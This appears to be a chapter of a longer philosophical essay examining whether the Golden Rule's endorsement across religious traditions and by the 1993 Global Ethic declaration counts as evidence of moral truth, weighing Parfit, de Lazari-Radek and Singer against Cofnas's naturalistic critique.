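In 1993, religious leaders who disagreed about God, the soul and life after death signed a declaration endorsing the Golden Rule as a norm for all humanity. Critics can show that the rule gives the wrong answer in particular cases, but its defenders can reply that teachers in many parts of the world have recommended it for more than two thousand years. Some philosophers treat this agreement as evidence of a moral truth.

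### What the leaders signed

The Parliament of the World's Religions first met in Chicago in 1893. Braybrooke writes in *Interfaith's Foundational Document* that its president, Charles Bonney, already hoped "to make the Golden Rule the basis" for cooperation between religions. For the centenary meeting, the Swiss Catholic theologian Hans Küng drafted a declaration with input from nearly 200 scholars. Twenty presidents of the Parliament, including the Dalai Lama, signed it before it went to a larger assembly, as the Associated Press reported in *World's religious leaders declare global ethic for humankind* (1993). The delegates debated the text intensely and adopted it on 4 September, according to the Global Ethic Foundation's *Global Ethic Standards*. An introduction to Küng's *Toward a Global Ethic* (1993) gives the number of signatories as 143, including Buddhists, Christians, Hindus, Jews,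 Muslims, Sikhs and Neo-Pagans.

The Parliament of the World's Religions' *Declaration Toward a Global Ethic* (1993) first demands humane treatment for every human being, regardless of age, sex, race, religion or abilities. The signatories then give the Golden Rule in its negative and positive forms and call it an "irrevocable, unconditional norm for all areas of life". They write that four ancient guidelines arise from it, against killing, stealing, lying and sexual immorality.

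The bans on killing, stealing and lying follow easily from the rule, since hardly anyone wants to be killed, robbed or lied to. The ban on sexual immorality is harder to derive. The signatories explain that nobody has the right to degrade others to mere sex objects, and role reversal does count against doing so. But many religions also forbid acts between willing adults that harm nobody else, and role reversal gives no more reason against these than against Paula and Greg's forbidden wine. In 2018 the Parliament added a fifth guideline, against greed and in favour of caring for the Earth. The current text, *Towards a Global Ethic*, presents all five as arising from the rule. If the signatories had really derived their guidelines from the rule, they would probably not have missed one for 25 years. More likely, they took the guidelines from their own traditions and found that the rule fitted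 them.

The signatories acknowledged serious differences between their religions and affirmed the shared ethic "each on the basis of our own religious or ethical grounds". They did not offer their agreement as proof. It would be weak evidence anyway, because they were all responding to one draft at a meeting for people who hoped to find common ground. Anyone who wants to use agreement as evidence has to look to the ancient teachers instead.

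### The argument from agreement

The Golden Rule could be widespread without being fundamental. Many traditions teach people to be hospitable to guests, but few treat this as the basis of all morality. A widespread belief can also be false. Many ancient civilizations permitted slavery, and their agreement is poor evidence that slavery was right, because slaveholders had an interest in thinking so.

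Philosophers who argue from agreement therefore try to exclude other explanations for the agreement, especially evolution. Natural selection favours beliefs that help people survive and reproduce, whether or not those beliefs are true. If natural selection explains why people hold a moral belief, the belief may lose its justification, though this would not show that it is false. Philosophers call this an evolutionary debunking argument. The usual example is the belief that incest is wrong, which may have spread because inbreeding causes genetic disorders.

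Parfit argued in 2011 that the Golden Rule avoids this problem because several of the earliest civilizations had "independently proclaimed and accepted" it, and belief in it was "clearly not the product of evolutionary forces". If neither copying nor evolution explains the agreement, perhaps people in different places recognised the same moral truth.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, developed a more detailed version, which they revised in a book in 2014. (This is Peter Singer, the utilitarian, not Marcus Singer.) They wanted to defend Sidgwick's principle that one person's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. They proposed three conditions for treating a moral intuition as highly reliable:

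1. Careful reflection leads to the conviction that it is self-evident.
2. Other careful thinkers independently agree.
3. There is no plausible explanation of the intuition as the result of evolution or another process that does not track the truth.

The Golden Rule is their evidence for the second condition. They claim that leading Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Hindu and Buddhist thinkers independently reached a similar principle and regarded it as the essence of morality. They admit that these versions of the rule do not require universal benevolence, but think the versions do require impartiality.

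The argument depends heavily on the word "independently". Suppose that a teacher is twice as likely to recommend the rule if it is true as if it is false, and that we start by thinking it equally likely to be either. (The numbers are invented.)

| Who recommends the rule | Odds that it is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Five teachers, each independently | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| Three teachers, each independently | 8 to 1 | 89% |
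| Five teachers, four of whom copied the fifth | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Any number who would have recommended it even if it were false | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The five traditions are probably not five independent sources. Jesus was a Jewish teacher quoting Jewish scripture, and Buddhism and Hinduism developed alongside each other in India. Counting each pair as one source leaves three, which would still be good evidence if the teachers meant the same thing and would have been less likely to recommend the rule if it were false. Cofnas (2022) disputes both assumptions in *The Golden Rule: A Naturalistic Perspective*.

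### Whether the rule is fundamental

Cofnas argues that the rule is the essence of morality only in Christianity. Collections of quotations give a different impression because they leave out the rest of each tradition.

| Tradition | Evidence that the rule is central | Cofnas's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Christianity | Jesus says that the rule is the law and the prophets | Accepts that it is central |
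| Judaism | Hillel says that the rest of the Torah is commentary | Rabbinic texts declare 15 different things, including the sabbath, charity and living in Israel, equal to the whole law |
| Hinduism | The Mahabharata calls the rule the whole of dharma | Commentators scarcely discuss it separately, and nonviolence matters much more |
| Confucianism | Confucius offers it when a student asks for one word to guide a whole life | It fits uneasily into an ethic based on virtues |
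| Buddhism | The Buddha asks how he can inflict on others what displeases him | Nothing he says makes this the essence of morality |

This argument is convincing for Buddhism and fairly convincing for Hinduism, but weaker for Judaism. A rabbi who says that charity equals all the other commandments is praising charity, whereas Hillel says that the other commandments explain the rule. Kister's evidence about ancient Jewish summaries of the Torah also supports a central role for the rule. Confucius's answer to his student also sounds like a claim about what is fundamental, even if later Confucians paid more attention to other things.

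The rule is not clearly the whole of morality in Christianity either. When a lawyer in Luke's Gospel says what a person must do to inherit eternal life, he puts loving God before loving one's neighbour, and Jesus agrees.

But the rule can be true without being fundamental, just as 7 + 5 = 12 is true even though mathematicians rarely discuss it. This part of Cofnas's reply counts against de Lazari-Radek and Singer's claim that the traditions regarded the rule as the essence of morality. It does not refute Parfit's simpler claim that several civilizations accepted the rule.

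### Who counts as a neighbour

Leviticus 19:18 forbids revenge and grudges against "the sons of your people" and commands love for one's *reia*, or fellow. Together, the two commands suggest that a fellow is another Israelite. Cofnas reports that most rabbinic commentators took the word to mean Jews, or only religious Jews. The medieval philosopher Maimonides, for instance, understood it as a brother in the Torah and its commandments. Some Jewish authorities, however, take it to mean everyone.

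Sixteen verses later, Leviticus commands the Israelites to love the foreigner who lives among them as themselves, "for you were strangers in the land of Egypt". This extends the command beyond their own people, though not to everyone, through role reversal, since they know what it is like to be foreigners. In Luke, when the lawyer asks Jesus who his neighbour is, Jesus answers with a story about a Samaritan, a member of a group many Jews despised, who stops to help an injured man. Both texts suggest that the rule can widen a person's idea of who deserves moral concern, but in each case a teacher had to prompt this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also finds that the rule had a "highly circumscribed social scope" in the cultures where it began.

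The signatories of the 1993 declaration demanded humane treatment for every human being, so they did not rely on the Golden Rule to determine whom it applies to.

The narrow scope matters for the argument about evolution. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016), a reply to critics, Singer and de Lazari-Radek expect evolution to produce concern for oneself, relatives, partners in cooperation and members of small groups, typically no more than 200 people, but not for outsiders who offer no prospect of cooperation. If ancient teachers applied the Golden Rule mainly to their own communities, evolution can explain most of the concern it requires. The argument is stronger for a rule that covers strangers, but fewer traditions clearly taught one.

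### Two kinds of impartiality

A rule can cover everyone without giving everyone's interests equal weight. Singer and de Lazari-Radek discuss a case of Parfit's in which, after a shipwreck, you can save either yourself or a stranger who has longer to live. They think we have most reason to do what is impartially best, which here means saving the stranger. Gensler's formula lets you save yourself if you would not object to the stranger doing the same in your position. It applies one standard to both of you, which is a weaker kind of impartiality.

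De Lazari-Radek and Singer need the traditions to agree on giving everyone's interests equal weight, but Cofnas finds no such agreement. In the Sermon on the Mount, Jesus tells people to offer the other cheek to someone who hits them, which gives their own interests less weight than their abuser's. Confucians rejected equal concern outright. Mencius called the philosopher Mozi a beast for teaching "inclusive care", because he thought it denied people's special duties to their fathers.

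Mozi defended something like equal concern in the fourth century BCE, as did some Anglican theologians in the eighteenth century CE. Cofnas argues that they derived it from beliefs about God or Heaven, not from the Golden Rule. The theologian John Gay, for example, reasoned that people should promote everyone's happiness because God wants humans to be happy and can reward or punish them. Without God, this argument gives people no reason to promote everyone's happiness.

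Mozi is a less clear example. He also argued that if people regarded other states as they regard their own, nobody would start a war, because "one would do for others as one would do for oneself." This is close to the Golden Rule and appeals to the consequences of following it, though Heaven's impartiality remained important to his ethics. But Mozi was only one thinker, and later Confucians rejected him, so his view is weak evidence of a consensus.

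Crisp (2025), whose article has the same title as de Lazari-Radek and Singer's 2012 paper, does not discuss Cofnas but reaches a similar conclusion, that the principles in these traditions are mostly very far from impersonal utilitarianism. Crisp adds that an egoist could use the same method, since the traditions widely accept that some self-love is reasonable or even required. The command to love your neighbour as yourself seems to take self-love for granted.

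Agreement also cannot be the only thing that counts. If agreement among careful thinkers is evidence, their disagreement should be too, and Kant, who was certainly a careful thinker, called the Golden Rule trivial. Crisp thinks that philosophers who disagree with equally competent colleagues should suspend judgment.

Impartiality also came up when Peter Singer debated the rule at the HowTheLightGetsIn festival in London in September 2023. According to the Institute of Art and Ideas, he defended it against Daniel Markovits, a Yale law professor, and Carol Gilligan, a psychologist and feminist ethicist. The festival's description, *A rule to live by*, includes the objection that people who follow the rule impose their own values on others with different experiences and goals, as Nadia did with Owen's party.

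Singer and Markovits disagreed about impartiality in an exchange that the organisers published as *The end of objective morality?*. Gilligan's earlier work challenges impartiality on different grounds. Carse (1991) explains that Gilligan contrasts a justice orientation, which applies universal principles impartially, with a care orientation, which relies on sensitivity to other people's needs in a particular situation. This is a serious challenge to Singer's view that all reasons for action are impartial, but less of a challenge to the Golden Rule, which allows people to favour their own families.

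### Why teachers might recommend it anyway

Cofnas's last argument is that the rule would have appeared in many traditions whether or not it was true. Moral teachers wanted people to cooperate and understood basic psychology. Some noticed that people often behave better when they imagine themselves in someone else's place, because this arouses their empathy, and found a way to use this evolved response. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's third condition excludes any process that does not track the truth, but Cofnas points out that they seriously consider only evolution.

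The ancient stories give this explanation some support. Hillel was teaching a beginner who wanted to learn the whole law in a moment, and Confucius was answering a student who wanted a single word. A short, memorable rule suits both occasions. But teachers also put true things into short sentences, and Cofnas has no direct evidence that any teacher chose the rule only because it worked.

Cofnas's explanation does not require role reversal to work every time, so the mixed results of the experiments by Batson and colleagues do not count against it. Thomas Nagel doubted that feelings could explain the force of the question "How would you like it if someone did that to you?", because if it only made a bully uncomfortable, he could take a tranquillizer instead of stopping. Cofnas replies that some people do quiet their consciences with drink and drugs, and that others feel nothing when asked the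 question.

A defender can object that a belief may be both useful and true, like a belief about which mushrooms are poisonous. But that belief is useful because it is true, since someone with false beliefs about mushrooms may die. The Golden Rule could make neighbours more cooperative even if there were no moral truths. The agreement is then weak evidence, as in the last row of the table of odds. Cofnas accepts an exception for people who think morality is itself a natural phenomenon, such as a set of ways to cooperate. On that view, the rule's usefulness might be part of what makes it true.

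Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, warns against trusting either speculative evolutionary stories or confident claims that evolution cannot explain something. Parfit makes a claim of the second kind when he writes "clearly". Kahane also argues that the third condition excludes too much. Evolution almost certainly helps to explain why people think pain is bad, since an animal that enjoyed being injured would leave few descendants. If this explanation undermines the belief, people who follow Sidgwick's principle must give equal weight to everyone's good but have no justified view of what that good is. If the belief remains justified despite the explanation, a parent's belief that she should put her own children first may also remain justified.

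Gensler's formula is less exposed to this problem because it depends only on whether people object to others hurting them, not on a belief that pain is bad. People plainly do object, whatever evolution had to do with it. But the formula is much more precise than anything the ancient teachers said. Cofnas notes that modern defenders have added qualifications that most traditions did not understand as part of the rule. We cannot tell from the old sayings which reading of the rule is right, so teachers who agreed on them might still have disagreed about Owen's party.
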